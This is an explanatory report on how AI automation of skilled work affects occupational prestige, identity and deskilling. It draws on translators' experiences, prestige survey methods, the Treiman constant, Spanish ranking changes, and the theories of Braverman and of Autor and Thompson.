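# Occupational identity and prestige when AI automates skilled work

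## Prestige, identity and deskilling: the terms and the question

Occupational prestige is the social standing that people in general give an occupation. Sociologists have measured it since the 1940s by asking people to rate job titles, and occupations that take years to learn, such as law or chemistry, rank near the top. Skilled work also shapes how people see themselves, and for many it is a good part of what makes their days worthwhile. Artificial intelligence (AI) now does a growing share of the tasks central to skilled occupations. Economists have mostly studied how this affects jobs and wages. Its effect on the respect and self-respect that came with the work is a separate question, and harder to answer from data.

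Automation came to translation early. Petr Čermoch translates the subtitles of television shows and video games from English into Czech. The journalist Sarah O'Connor interviewed him for her book *We Are Not Machines* (2026) and described what the job takes in *The real risk of AI*, an interview with Allen. English has only one word for "you", but Czech has a formal and an informal one, so the translator has to decide when in a series two characters would switch. Puns are harder still, and making them work in another language is part of the pleasure. Čermoch called the work his dream job.

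Then the agencies that connect clients with freelance translators began translating subtitles by machine and paying translators to check and correct the output, a job the trade calls machine translation post-editing. According to the Financial Times' *How AI has de-skilled translation*, one big agency cut the rate it offered subtitle translators from $5 to $1.50 per minute of video when it made the switch. Čermoch still translates subtitles for a living, but he finds the new work "boring and bland and lifeless".

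### Pay, prestige, identity and meaning

Several things happened to Čermoch at once, though each can happen without the others. His rate of pay fell, and his work lost much of its meaning. Meaning here is a worker's sense that the work is worth doing and that their own part in it matters. Whether his occupational identity changed is less clear. Occupational identity is the part of a person's sense of who they are that comes from their occupation and its skills, and someone can hate translating and still think of himself as a translator. No translator can tell from his own experience whether the occupation has lost prestige, because prestige depends on what other people think of translators.

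Pay is the easiest to follow. In VoxEU's *Lost in translation* (2025), Carl Benedikt Frey and Pedro Llanos-Paredes compared local labour markets in the United States and found that translator employment declined where uptake of Google Translate was higher. The Financial Times reports that translators' share of US employment is down almost 20 per cent from its peak, and that their typical wage is now consistently below the economy-wide average for the first time. The newspaper infers that technology is undermining translators' status, which may be right, but the figures measure only employment and pay.

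Even the fall in translators' pay has mixed causes. *AI翻译冲击下，翻译行业从业者面临生存困境与转型抉择* (2026), from the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网), reports that people once called translation a "golden rice bowl". High-end written translation brought in 350 to 500 yuan per thousand characters in 2017, and the usual rate is now 150 to 200 or less. The article, based on interviews with four translators, attributes the decline to the pandemic and the retreat of foreign companies from China as well as AI.

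Occupations with higher pay usually have higher prestige. Nakao reports in *Occupational Prestige* that the education and earnings of an occupation's members account for between 70 and 80 per cent of the variation in prestige scores. Even so, there are some large discrepancies between pay and prestige. In a 1989 US survey, 1,166 people placed job titles on a nine-rung ladder of social standing, and the researchers converted the results to a scale from 0 to 100. Clergy scored 67, public grade school teachers 64, and bankers, who earned much more than either, 63.

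Prestige also differs from usefulness. Gmyrek, Lutz and Newlands (2024), in *Assessing Occupations Through Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 2,429 people in the United Kingdom. About half rated occupations for prestige, and the others rated them for social value, or how useful they are to society. The researchers used separate samples so that one judgement would not influence the other. AI could plausibly move these two ratings apart. For example, viewers may need good subtitles as much as ever, even if they come to think less of the person who checks them.

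A respected and well-paid job can still feel empty to the person in it. The software engineer who blogs as suzyahyah (2026), in *Grief of a Craftsman*, is still employed and does not complain about money. The engineer used to spend days working through textbooks and mathematics before building anything. Now AI does the gathering and consolidating, the work is "not even fun anymore", and the result is a "professional existential crisis". The engineer still seems to identify as a craftsman, which is why work without the craft hurts. Others describe a threat to the identity itself. Millspaugh (2025), in *The nature of the job*, collects fifteen such essays by programmers and quotes one by Annie Vella on engineers who "found our identity in building things" and not in overseeing them. People who write such essays are the ones who mind most, so the collection shows that the feeling exists but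 is little evidence of how common it is.

Work can also stay meaningful when its standing is low. *You sneak the human back in* (2026), a study in the journal *Work and Occupations*, found that some translators make room for interpretation and creative control in post-editing, which many in the trade dismiss as "scum work". Mao and Zheng (2026), in *Does GenAI Reliance Undermine Translators' Roles and Identities?*, report that translators' responses vary with how well they know AI and how confident they are in their own creativity and cultural knowledge. Čermoch's reaction is therefore one of several that the same change can produce.

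Dignity at work means that others treat a worker as a person of worth. It can be judged by security, discretion (the freedom to decide how to do the job), voice in decisions, and recognition. It can fall even in jobs that never had much prestige. In Amazon's older warehouses, workers walked as much as ten miles in a shift to fetch goods. *Inside the great deprofessionalisation*, Dunn's (2026) review of O'Connor's book, reports that in the newer ones robots bring the shelves and the workers stand still. Their feet ache less, but the work is lonelier and more monotonous, and some of them delete the clock from their screens so as not to watch the minutes pass. Dignity can also fall while people keep both job and title. In *Interpreters Are Suffering Worse Working Conditions as Employers Integrate AI* (Thompson, 2026), interpreters at the US company LanguageLine Solutions describe heavier workloads,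 erratic schedules and burnout.

### Three cases of deskilling

Deskilling is a fall in the skill or discretion that an occupation requires of its workers. The sociologist Harry Braverman did much to popularize the term, arguing in 1974 that managers deliberately break up skilled work. People use the term for three rather different situations, all of which occur in translation.

People may stop doing the task altogether. In China, machines alone now deliver nearly 30 per cent of translation jobs, according to figures that Peng Tianyang, dean of a graduate school of translation in Beijing, gave at a book fair (樊, 2026, *AI抢走翻译员“饭碗”？*). Some of the loss falls on people who have not yet entered the occupation. Huxiu's translators say that beginners used to gain experience from cheap, simple orders. Clients now want only veterans, so beginners cannot get the work that would give them experience.

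In other cases, the worker stays and supervises the machine. Peng estimated that machine translation with human post-editing made up about 40 per cent of jobs. The arrangement is old. Freund and Mann (2025) point out that many weavers kept working after the power loom arrived, but spent their time fixing mechanical faults and coordinating work across several looms. Supervision may not always take less skill. Mark Rawson, a translator in Taiwan, told O'Connor that checking a machine's translation properly is "two or three times harder" than translating, because one has to scrutinise both texts at once. But supervisors clearly have less discretion. Translators say that it is difficult to think of a fresh solution with a finished one in front of them, and at the new rates they have no time to look for one. Supervision can also go well. Swedish miners whom O'Connor met now direct self-driving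 trucks from a control room, and they talk about being in charge of the trucks. They had negotiated the change with their employer beforehand.

In the remaining case, people with less training can now do the task. O'Connor reports that many experienced translators refuse post-editing work and less skilled people take their place. This can threaten pay, as a comparison in *Expertise* (Autor and Thompson, 2026) illustrates. Crossing guards and air traffic controllers both keep moving traffic from colliding, but the median guard in the United States earns $36,370 a year, while the median controller, whose knowledge is scarce, earns $137,380. If a tool let anyone with a week's training direct aircraft, that gap would be hard to sustain. Prestige would be expected to fall too, since it closely follows education and earnings, but that pattern comes from comparisons between occupations and does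 not establish that a single occupation loses standing when its training requirements fall.

The same machines can also raise the skill that an occupation demands. Cuennet, who translates from German into French in Switzerland, told Ara Balears in *Now I do believe that machines can affect my profession* that clients send the easy texts to a machine and only the difficult ones to him. He has less work, and a count of translators' jobs would show that decline but not the increase in difficulty.

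In an interview with the Norwegian newspaper Klassekampen (*Hva om KI ikke stjeler jobben din*, 2026), O'Connor says that whether the change goes well for a worker depends largely on whether the machine takes the tasks that worker likes. Translators lost the part of the job they loved, while the software developers she met lost routine coding and gained time for solving problems. This seems right, but it applies better to individuals than to occupations. *Grief of a Craftsman* is also by a software developer, but one for whom the slow technical work was the part worth having.

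### What is different about AI

As of December 2026, the strongest AI models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. They work as agents, alone or in large teams, carrying out many steps without a person directing each one. They have also solved famous open problems in research mathematics. Earlier automation mostly took over routine work that an engineer or programmer could reduce to explicit rules. AI can do some of the work that people learn over years and could not fully write down. The difference shows in estimates of AI exposure, which is how much of an occupation's work AI could do or speed up. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) compares seven sets of these estimates. In those released since 2020, exposure rises with an occupation's salary and the complexity of its work, unlike in earlier waves of automation. In *Nine Raters,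 One Index* (2025), graduates rank 25 percentile points higher in exposure than workers who stopped at secondary school.

If high pay and long education go with high prestige, then the occupations most exposed to AI are broadly those with the most prestige to lose. They are also not the ones that most need relief from drudgery. Yu (2026), in *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?*, scored 754 US occupations on 21 items describing unpleasant working conditions and found that AI exposure is higher where the work is less dull, dirty and dangerous. Much of that link reflects other differences between the occupations. It shrank after Yu adjusted for physical demands, wages and required education, training and experience, and on one of the two exposure measures it was no longer distinguishable from zero.

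Exposure to AI does not by itself show what employers will do with the technology. Autor and Thompson complain that economists habitually equate exposure with job loss. Equating it with loss of respect would be just as hasty.

### The evidence

Several kinds of evidence bear on the question, and they measure different things:

- Prestige surveys measure how people rate the standing of occupations. Their best-known result, the Treiman constant, is that people rank occupations in nearly the same order across countries and decades.
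- Theories of automation supply predictions about which workers lose standing and why, which the other evidence can then support or undercut.
- Historical records track wages, training and numbers of workers in trades that machines changed. Historians usually have to infer prestige from these.
- The history of printers, who met the Linotype and later the computer, allows a comparison of two machines within one craft.
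- Experiments measure how people judge a piece of work, or feel about doing it, when researchers vary the part that AI plays.
- Worker surveys measure what people say about meaning, identity and the prospect of losing their work.
- Studies of programmers, mathematicians and other professions that already use AI describe how tasks and self-image change on the job.
- Comparisons of institutions, such as unions and licensing rules, ask whether workers with more protection fared better when similar machines arrived.

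Almost no study measures the prestige of a skilled occupation before and after AI automates it. The UK ratings that Gmyrek and colleagues analysed could serve as a baseline, since they date from March 2022, some months before ChatGPT's release, but someone would have to ask the public the same questions again.

Even when automation and prestige are both measured well, a change in one may not explain a change in the other. Between 1964 and 1989, as banks were installing cash machines, the prestige score of American bank tellers fell from 50 to 43. But the score of bankers, whose work no cash machine could do, also fell, from 72 to 63.

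## How people in different countries rank occupations

NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, has run four large prestige surveys in the United States, in 1947, 1963–65, 1989 and 2012. *Measuring Occupational Prestige on the 2012 General Social Survey* (Smith and Son, 2014) describes the latest. The way researchers produce the scores partly determines how much the Treiman constant should reassure people whose occupations face AI.

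### Ninety cards and nine boxes

The raters in 2012 were 1,001 adults in the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American households. Near the end of a face-to-face interview, the interviewer gave each person 90 cards, each with a job title, and a board showing the same nine-rung ladder as in 1989, with boxes numbered from 1 at the bottom to 9 at the top. People sorted the cards into the boxes, using the top box for occupations with "the highest possible social standing" and the bottom box for those with the lowest. They could move cards afterwards and set aside any title they could not place.

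Hout, Smith and Marsden (2015), in *Prestige and Socioeconomic Scores for the 2010 Census Codes*, explain how the piles of cards became scores. The study covered 860 titles, far too many for one sitting, so the researchers divided them into twelve batches. Everyone rated the same 20 common titles plus 70 that only their own batch contained. About 83 people therefore rated a typical title. The average rating converts to a scale from 0 to 100:

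prestige score = 12.5 × (average rating − 1)

Suppose five people put the card for "translator" in boxes 5, 6, 6, 7 and 8. The average is 6.4, so the score is 12.5 × (6.4 − 1), or 67.5, about what American clergy scored in 1989. Moving the average by one box changes the score by 12.5 points, so the seven points that bank tellers lost between 1964 and 1989 equal a drop of a little over half a box.

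Changes of that size are hard to detect in a single occupation. If individual ratings of a title typically lie about two boxes (25 points) from their average, which seems plausible, then an average over 83 people has a standard error of about 2.7 points. Two surveys of that size could differ by 7 points by chance. If AI lowered an occupation's standing by half a box, a repeat of the 2012 survey might not detect it unless the researchers recruited more raters for the titles they cared about or pooled similar occupations.

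Some raters are more generous than others, so Hout and colleagues used a statistical model to subtract each person's general tendency to rate high or low. They also dropped eight people who had put every occupation in the same box. In 1989, researchers included two occupations that do not exist, "fooser" and "persologist", and roughly half of the people asked to rate one of them did so, presumably going by the sound of the word. Surveys that ask the public to rate new occupations created by AI will probably get some ratings of the same kind.

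### What a fall in pay would predict

Hout and colleagues also worked out how closely prestige follows education and pay. For this they used a different score, the percentage of an occupation's ratings that fell in box 5 or above. The ordinary scores crowd together in the middle, with a quarter of all occupations less than five points from the average, and the percentages spread them out better. They measured education by the percentage of an occupation's members with at least some college, and pay by the percentage earning $45,000 a year or more. Across 539 occupations, the simplest version of their equation was:

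percentage of ratings at 5 or above = 2.98 + 0.433 × (percentage with some college) + 0.440 × (percentage earning $45,000 or more)

The equation accounts for about 70 per cent of the variation between occupations. For an occupation in which 80 per cent of members have some college and 60 per cent earn at least $45,000, it predicts that 64 per cent of ratings will be in box 5 or above. If a machine took over the best-paid part of the work, and only 40 per cent still earned that much, the prediction would drop to about 55 per cent. Hout and colleagues prefer a version that first converts each percentage *p* into ln((*p* + 1)/(101 − *p*)), which keeps extreme occupations from dominating the result. In that version, the prediction drops by about 8 points instead of 9.

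In the equation, a severe loss of earnings predicts a noticeable but moderate loss of standing. A change in pay that does not cross the $45,000 threshold has no effect on the prediction, even if a lawyer's income halves from $200,000 to $100,000.

The prediction may be unreliable for several reasons. The equation compares different occupations in one year, and well-paid occupations usually also carry more authority or are harder to enter. Those advantages may survive when pay falls. The people in the occupation also keep their degrees, so the education term keeps the prediction high until less educated recruits replace them. Most raters don't know what a translator now earns for a minute of subtitles, so their opinion may rest on what they thought of translators twenty years ago.

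Education counted for more than pay in an occupation's prestige in data from the 1960s and 1989, but the two counted about equally in 2012. Hout and colleagues leave open whether this shift came from a change in public opinion or in the Census Bureau's categories. Prestige could also influence pay, if people in admired occupations find it easier to defend what they earn.

The same equation is the basis of a socioeconomic index, which scores an occupation by its workers' education and pay. Researchers often use such indices instead of prestige ratings, and they work better for tracing careers across generations. They would be a poor way to study how AI affects an occupation's standing, because they are calculated partly from pay and so fall when pay falls, whether or not anyone thinks less of the occupation.

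### The Treiman constant

Donald Treiman compared prestige studies from about 60 countries in *Occupational Prestige in Comparative Perspective* (1977). People in rich and poor countries ranked occupations in much the same order. The average correlation between pairs of countries was about 0.8, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no relationship. Michael Hout and Thomas DiPrete later called this regularity the Treiman constant.

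Treiman argues that occupations rank similarly across countries because the division of labour is similar. Every complex society needs people to govern, heal, judge, build and carry, so it ends up with a similar set of occupations. Some of these occupations control scarce things, such as specialised knowledge, property or authority over others, and this control gives their members power. They can use that power to obtain privileges, above all high pay, and people respect both the power and the privilege.

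On this account, though, the ranking stays constant only as long as the distribution of power does. Translators owe some of their standing to the fact that few other people can read both texts. If a machine makes that ability widely available, translators have less to control, and by Treiman's reasoning we would expect their prestige to fall eventually.

The order has also been stable over time, at least in the United States. Fossum and Moore (1975), in *The stability of longitudinal and cross-sectional occupational prestige rankings*, had undergraduates rank occupations and compared the result with older studies. The correlation was 0.95 with a study from 1968, 0.93 with one from 1947 and 0.88 with one from 1925. Students from different regions and with different politics ranked occupations similarly. Agreement weakens as the gap in time grows, which suggests slow drift, but most of the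 order stayed in place over half a century that included the Depression and a world war.

Occupations also rank similarly across countries by pay. *Occupational earning potential* (Oesch, Lipps and colleagues, 2025) ranks occupations by the percentile of their median full-time earnings among all full-time earnings in a country. Averaged over the five countries studied, domestic cleaners are at the 11th percentile and medical doctors at the 91st. From the 1990s to the 2010s, rankings from different decades in the same country correlated at 0.92 on average, and those from different countries at 0.81. Over the longer period from the 1970s to the 2020s, the correlation was 0.85 in the United States and 0.75 in Sweden. Researchers can extend such comparisons back to the nineteenth century by ranking occupations by education instead of pay.

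Oesch and colleagues interpret their results as support for the Treiman constant, but note that the correlations concern only relative position. The gaps between occupations can shrink or grow without changing their order. If AI narrowed the pay gap between professionals and everyone else, the ranking could stay the same.

Individual occupations can also fall far while the correlation stays high. If the top ten in a list of 207 occupations all dropped 100 places and the hundred below them each moved up ten, the rank correlation between the old list and the new one would still be 0.93, as high as the figure Fossum and Moore found for 1947. The Treiman constant is therefore good evidence that AI will not overturn the whole ranking, but rather weak evidence about what will happen to programmers or translators.

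### Spain, 1991 and 2013

Evidence from Spain raises doubts about the Treiman constant. Garcia-Mainar and Montuenga (2025), in *Is the “Treiman constant” actually constant?*, compared two Spanish prestige surveys 22 years apart. When they sorted the occupations into 66 broad groups, the rank correlation between the surveys was 0.734, which they consider fairly standard. With 207 narrower groups, it was only 0.556. Part of this gap is probably noise, since random errors in the ratings of single occupations tend to cancel out within a broad group. But some occupations moved too far in the rankings for noise to be a likely explanation.

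| Occupational group | Rank in 1991 (of 207) | Rank in 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Legislators and senior officials | 5 | 207 |
| Finance professionals | 18 | 80 |
| Librarians and archivists | 26 | 98 |
| Typists | 75 | 129 |
| Receptionists | 103 | 173 |
| Firefighters | 88 | 15 |
| Nursing care assistants | 133 | 32 |
| Building electricians | 144 | 54 |
| Numerical clerks | 148 | 56 |
| Industrial robot operators | 180 | 120 |

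Managers and clerks generally fell, while craft workers, machine operators and care workers rose. Professionals and technicians mostly stayed in the top third, and farm and unskilled workers near the bottom.

The financial crisis can explain at most part of the change in Spain's rankings between 1991 and 2013. It is consistent with the collapse of legislators and the decline of finance professionals. In mid-2013 unemployment stood at 26 per cent, and much of the public blamed politicians, businessmen and bankers. There had also been corruption scandals. In 1991 the country had recently joined the European Community after a successful transition to democracy, and its politicians may have received some of the credit. But the two groups of politicians that fell by over 200 places account for only about an eighth of the gap between the observed correlation of 0.556 and a perfect 1. Librarians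 and receptionists also fell, and the public had little obvious reason to blame them for the crisis.

Automation is another possible explanation. Word processors and office software could well have lowered the standing of typists and secretaries. But numerical clerks, whose work software also transformed, rose by 92 places. Many machine operators and craft workers also rose, although Garcia-Mainar and Montuenga cite estimates that put the probability of automation in their groups above 60 per cent. The two economists suggest that as these trades shrank and their workers aged, Spaniards began to see those who remained as necessary. This would mean that automation can raise the standing of the workers who remain. The economists could not test the idea because they had no measure of exposure to robots at this level of detail.

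Changes in pay do not seem to be the cause. Garcia-Mainar and Montuenga report that the ranking of Spanish occupations by wages was very stable over the period. Given Spanish wages, the American equation would have predicted much less movement than there was, which is perhaps the best reason not to use such equations to forecast what AI will do.

Immigrants rose from less than 1 per cent of employed people in Spain in 1990 to almost 11 per cent at the end of 2013, and in the 2013 survey occupations with more immigrants had lower prestige. Occupations with a large public sector share also scored lower that year, probably because the prestige of politicians and officials had fallen so far. Garcia-Mainar and Montuenga also mention a political explanation. In Switzerland, people far from the political centre give less weight to education and authority when they judge occupations and think more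 highly of manual work, and Spain may have moved in that direction as new parties grew during the recession.

Both surveys asked people to rate occupations as they believed society saw them, so a Spaniard who admired electricians could still have rated them low, thinking that others did not. Reported standing might then lag behind private opinion for years, or change quickly when newspapers report many corruption cases. Garcia-Mainar and Montuenga say they cannot predict in which direction this would shift the results.

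The Spanish study is relevant to AI mainly as a warning against attributing changes in occupational prestige to technology too quickly. Prestige can change greatly within 22 years, and a researcher who looked only at typists and robot operators could conclude that machines caused the changes, but the other occupations in the table would not support that conclusion.

### Who does the rating

A national score is an average, so it can hide disagreement. An occupation that scores 60 might get 60 from everyone, or 75 from half of the population and 45 from the other half. Lynn and Ellerbach, in *A Position with a View* (2017), found that views of the occupational hierarchy vary with people's education. Their work also suggests that the average order can stay stable, consistent with the Treiman constant, while groups within the population differ from it.

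Rankings vary with gender and workplace as well as education. In the 1991 Spanish survey, women rated most occupations lower than men did, but not those in which many women worked. Garcia-Mainar and Montuenga point out that a survey with more women could therefore show these occupations gaining prestige even if nobody had changed their mind. Researchers have also found that rankings differ between Swedish workplaces and can differ from the national ranking.

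Prestige matters to workers largely through the people they meet, such as colleagues, clients and relatives. If AI first lowers software developers' standing among the managers who work with them, national average ratings will show the change late and understate it. A developer could also lose respect at work but keep it among relatives.

People also rate occupations differently when asked about social value instead of prestige. Newlands and Lutz (2024), in *Occupational Prestige and Occupational Social Value in the United Kingdom*, turned the British ratings from March 2022 into scores for 576 job titles. Highly educated occupations ranked highest and stigmatised or illegal ones lowest. Prestige and social value scores were correlated but distinct, so a survey of one cannot replace a survey of the other. Care assistants and firefighters may have risen in Spain partly because the public gave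 more weight to usefulness when judging prestige, although the Spanish surveys did not measure social value separately.

### Language models as raters

Surveys like these are slow and expensive, so *A Technological Construction of Society* (Gmyrek, Lutz and Newlands, 2024) tested whether a language model could supply the ratings. It compared scores for 580 occupations from GPT-4, an OpenAI model released in 2023, with those of the British respondents. The correlation was high in every major occupational group, for both prestige and social value. GPT-4's scores were higher overall, however, and differed substantially from the respondents' for many individual occupations, especially stigmatised ones and new digital ones.

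That pattern makes GPT-4 a better guide to the established ranking than to changes in it. The Treiman constant makes high correlations fairly easy to achieve, since any rater who knows the usual opinion of doctors and cleaners will get most of the list right. A study of AI needs accurate ratings of the few occupations whose rank is changing, and GPT-4 did badly on new digital jobs. A model may also reproduce views from older texts after public opinion has changed.

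Language models show a similar weakness when they rate occupations for AI exposure. *Nine Raters, One Index* gave nine models the same job tasks and instructions. Their rankings agreed fairly well, with correlations between 0.74 and 0.92, but their absolute scores differed widely. Depending on the model, the share of British jobs that scored above the halfway mark ranged from under 0.1 per cent to 38 per cent. A model's ranking of occupations may be usable even where its absolute scores are not, but a fall in the standing of skilled work as a whole would show up only in absolute scores.

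### Occupations that become associated with women

The best long-run evidence that an occupation can lose prestige concerns gender. Because old surveys are scarce, Jiang (2025), in *The Cultural Devaluation of Feminized Work*, used 127 billion words of American English published between 1900 and 2019. For each decade he trained a word embedding, a model that represents each word as a list of numbers and gives similar lists to words used in similar contexts. He then measured how close job titles were to words such as "esteemed" as opposed to "lowly", and to "she" as opposed to "he".

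Text measures prestige only indirectly, so Jiang compared his text-based measures with the surveys. He used a general measure of prestige and three narrower ones: potency (how powerful an occupation seems), moral standing and liveliness. Together, the four explained nearly half of the variation in survey scores. That is enough to study broad patterns, but the estimate for any one occupation could be far off.

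Jiang compared each occupation with itself in other decades, which controls for permanent differences between occupations such as nursing and engineering. When an occupation became more closely associated with women, its general prestige and potency declined, but its moral standing did not change. His figures imply that a one-standard-deviation increase in the association lowered potency by about 0.28 standard deviations and general prestige by about 0.19. The declines remained after he allowed for changes in pay, education and required skills, and for the possibility that occupations lose prestige before women enter them.

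Comparisons of occupations in a single year give quite different results. In the 2012 American ratings, the share of women in an occupation made no significant difference to its prestige once Hout and colleagues had accounted for education and pay. In Spain, occupations in which over 80 per cent of workers were women had lower prestige than mixed ones in 1991 and higher prestige in 2013. These findings need not contradict Jiang's. Occupations differ in so many other respects that a single-year comparison can show no penalty even if individual occupations lost standing as they became more associated with women. He also measured how strongly occupations were associated with women in language, which often does not match the actual number of women in them.

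This gap between image and reality was widest in the best-paid occupations. Women's share of American architects rose from 9.5 per cent in 1980 to 28.2 per cent in 2010, yet architects became slightly more closely associated with men in the texts. By the 1980s more than 70 per cent of medical science professors and instructors were women, but writers still treated the occupation as male. Jiang suggests that people picture an occupation through its most visible members, such as law partners and senior doctors, and that women mostly entered in more junior positions. High-wage occupations kept a male image and largely escaped the loss of prestige, which was greatest among low- and middle-wage occupations.

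Something similar could happen with AI. If machines take over the work of junior lawyers, the public may still picture a barrister in court, and law may keep its prestige even as many lawyers do less skilled work. Occupations without famous members, such as translation or bookkeeping, would have less protection. The analogy is imperfect, since the prejudice that lowers the value of women's work has no exact counterpart in attitudes to machines. Still, it suggests that an occupation's standing depends on who or what people imagine doing the work, as well as on what the work requires.

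Jiang's study also found that the loss of symbolic value accounted for 22 to 26 per cent of the negative link between an occupation's association with women and its hourly wages. If prestige can affect pay in this way, then when an occupation loses standing to AI, its pay might fall further than the change in its tasks would justify.

### Where AI exposure falls in the ranking

Few studies compare AI exposure with prestige ratings directly, so one has to infer the relationship from pay and education. *Nine Raters, One Index* reports large differences in exposure between occupational groups in Britain. On a scale where the least exposed worker is at 0 and the most exposed at 100, senior managers, professionals and technicians average 69, and junior managers, associate professionals and clerical workers average 65. Skilled trades, care and sales workers average 29, and machine operators and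 unskilled workers 14. Writing and reading long documents are among the most exposed activities, while those that require physical strength and stamina are among the least. Nearly all of the difference in exposure between graduates and other workers comes from the occupations they hold. Within the same occupation, graduates are only about 3 points more exposed than workers who stopped at secondary school.

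Older measures showed the opposite pattern. *The future of employment* (2017), in which Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne estimated how likely computers were to take over each occupation, gave higher risks to lower-paid work. The technology has changed since then, but *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* traces part of the shift from low-paid to high-paid work to what researchers assumed when measuring exposure. Frey and Osborne treated creativity, social skills and dexterity as obstacles to automation, which put telemarketers and insurance underwriters at the top of their list. A measure from 2018 rated tasks as less suitable for machines when mistakes would be serious, and its ratings show no relationship with salary. Later measures are based on what language models can do or what people use them for.

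On an average of five measures of exposure to AI, the best-paid jobs, mostly those of doctors and chief executives, ranked near the middle. Average exposure was highest in jobs that typically require a bachelor's degree. The education level below that, which includes plumbers, carpenters and dental hygienists, had the largest share of jobs that combine above-average pay with low exposure.

In India, exposure to AI can closely follow an older social hierarchy. *The Privilege of Exposure* (Mishra, 2026) studied about 83,000 employed graduates and found that those from the Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes, groups that have long faced discrimination, were 0.24 to 0.37 standard deviations less exposed than upper-caste graduates in the same district. A quarter of Scheduled Caste graduates and a third of Scheduled Tribe graduates did farm or unskilled work that AI hardly affects. Mishra writes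 of a labourer with a degree that "he has been displaced by something older". Pay generally rose with exposure, but on one measure it fell again among the most automatable clerical jobs. Highly exposed jobs therefore include both software development and data entry, which differ greatly in prospects and prestige.

So far the effect on pay has been too small to predict much change in standing. In Britain, the pay gap between a highly exposed occupation and a less exposed one was about 2 per cent narrower between 2023 and early 2026 than in 2022. It had been narrowing since 2017, well before ChatGPT, and the researchers do not attribute the change to AI. A 2 per cent difference would move few workers across an earnings line like the American one, and the 2012 equation would predict almost no loss of prestige from it.

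If AI reduces the standing of exposed occupations, the change would probably appear first among office professionals in the upper middle of the ranking, with skilled trades gaining on them from below. In Spain, however, building electricians had already climbed 90 places by 2013, and finance professionals had fallen 62. If electricians overtake accountants in a future survey, that would not necessarily be an effect of AI.

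## Theories of what automation does to the standing of skilled work

Treiman's explanation of prestige, that people respect those who control scarce things, implies that an occupation loses standing if it loses that control, but it doesn't predict when automation will cause this. Several other theories are more specific. Most concern skill, pay or the meaning of work, and are relevant to prestige mainly because prestige tends to follow education and pay.

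### Braverman: separating planning from execution

In *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974), Harry Braverman, who trained as a coppersmith, argued that a wage buys a person's time but not a fixed amount of work. The employer still has to get the work done, which is difficult while workers know more about the job than managers do. If only the machinist knows how long a cut should take, the machinist also decides how fast to go. Managers therefore study the job, move the knowledge into a planning office and give workers instructions. Braverman took this idea from Frederick Winslow Taylor, the American engineer who founded "scientific management", and called it the separation of conception from execution.

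Once planning is removed from a job, the employer can divide the remaining work into simple steps and pay only for the skill each step requires. Charles Babbage described this saving in 1832. Suppose a job takes two hours of skilled work at $40 an hour and six hours of simple work at $15. If a craftsman does all of it at the skilled rate, the job costs $320. If a labourer does the simple work instead, it costs $170, even if nobody works any faster.

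Machines take this further by building the planning into the equipment. In one of Braverman's examples, the numerically controlled machine tool, a programmer in an office prepares the instructions, and the machinist mostly loads and watches the machine.

Braverman's theory predicts that ordinary workers in an automated occupation will need less skill, have less discretion and earn less, while knowledge becomes concentrated in a small group of planners. The theory would be wrong if most automated occupations came to require more skill from their ordinary workers, or if those workers took over the planning. Braverman did not accept workers' longer schooling as evidence of rising skill, because years of schooling do not show what a job requires. He also thought the US Census had made the workforce look more skilled by classing factory machine operators as "semi-skilled".

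Subtitle translation fits much of this account, since the agencies split the job into a machine draft and a cheaper human check. But developers trained translation systems on texts that translators had already published, so no manager had to watch and time Čermoch to find out how he worked. If AI usually acquires skills this way, workers have less chance to resist than Taylor's machinists, who could at least slow down when the observer arrived.

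*Artificial Intelligence and work* (2022), a review of social science research, describes a current arrangement close to what Braverman expected. In "humanly extended automation", people do low-skill tasks that serve an automated process, for instance in warehouses, because they do them better or more cheaply than machines. The review also cites a warning that new jobs may appear mainly where wages are too low to make automation worthwhile.

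Braverman's critics accepted that some crafts had declined but denied that this was the general trend. The sociologist Kenneth Spenner reviewed the American evidence in the 1980s and found no dramatic overall rise or fall in skill. He separated the complexity of the work from autonomy, since a job can become more complex while the worker gets less say in how to do it. He also separated changes within jobs from changes in how many people hold each kind of job.

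The second distinction matters because the average skill level of a workforce can stay the same while some of its jobs come to require less skill. Suppose a factory has 80 machinists whose work rates 6 out of 10 for skill and 20 planners whose work rates 9, for an average of 6.6. New machines then reduce the rating of the machinists' work to 5, and the factory shifts to 60 machinists and 40 planners. Every machinist's job now takes less skill, as Braverman would predict, but the average across the workforce is still 6.6.

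Paul Attewell argued in *The Deskilling Controversy* (1987) that case studies of declining crafts could not establish a general trend. Studies that cover only trades damaged by machines cannot show how common the damage is. The same caution applies to translators, who became a standard example of what AI does to skilled work because their trade did badly. Employers also have goals besides control, and a firm that needs reliable or unusual work may lose money by making its workers easy to replace.

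Braverman's steps still describe what can happen where managers want control and can get it. But this criticism undercuts the claim that automation must end that way, so the theory needs a way to predict which occupations will lose skill.

### Autor and Thompson: which tasks the machine takes

In Autor and Thompson's theory, the effect of automation on an occupation depends on which tasks remain. They define expertise as the capability to perform a particular task. It earns a premium when it is scarce, and it keeps out people who lack it. An occupation combines expert tasks with simple ones, and each worker must be able to do all the tasks that machines do not. If a machine takes over the simple tasks, the remaining work requires more expertise on average, so pay rises and fewer people qualify. If it takes over the expert tasks, more people qualify and pay falls.

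Their formal model places workers and tasks on one scale of expertise from 0 to 1. A worker with expertise *e* can do any task *t* for which *e* ≥ *t*. Machines can do every expert task up to a level *I*, which rises over time. Each occupation also includes generic tasks, such as greeting customers, that need no expertise. In the model, only people do these tasks.

In an occupation whose hardest task is at 0.6, machines do the easier half of the expert tasks when *I* is 0.3. Workers still need expertise of 0.6, but they produce more and earn more. This is still true when *I* reaches 0.59. At 0.6, only the generic tasks are left, anyone can enter, and pay drops to the level of other occupations that need no expertise. Employment rises at first as newcomers arrive, then slowly shrinks. In this model, years of rising pay don't show that a partly automated occupation is safe.

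Accounting clerks and inventory clerks illustrate the theory. In 1980, both did a great deal of routine work that computers later took over. Accounting clerks lost basic bookkeeping and kept the problems that required judgement, while inventory clerks lost tasks such as computing prices and kept counting, stocking and weighing.

| United States | 1980 | 2018 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting clerks: typical real hourly wage | $13.07 | $18.17 | +39% |
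| Accounting clerks: number employed | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | −31% |
| Inventory clerks: typical real hourly wage | $14.30 | $12.43 | −13% |
| Inventory clerks: number employed | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | +175% |

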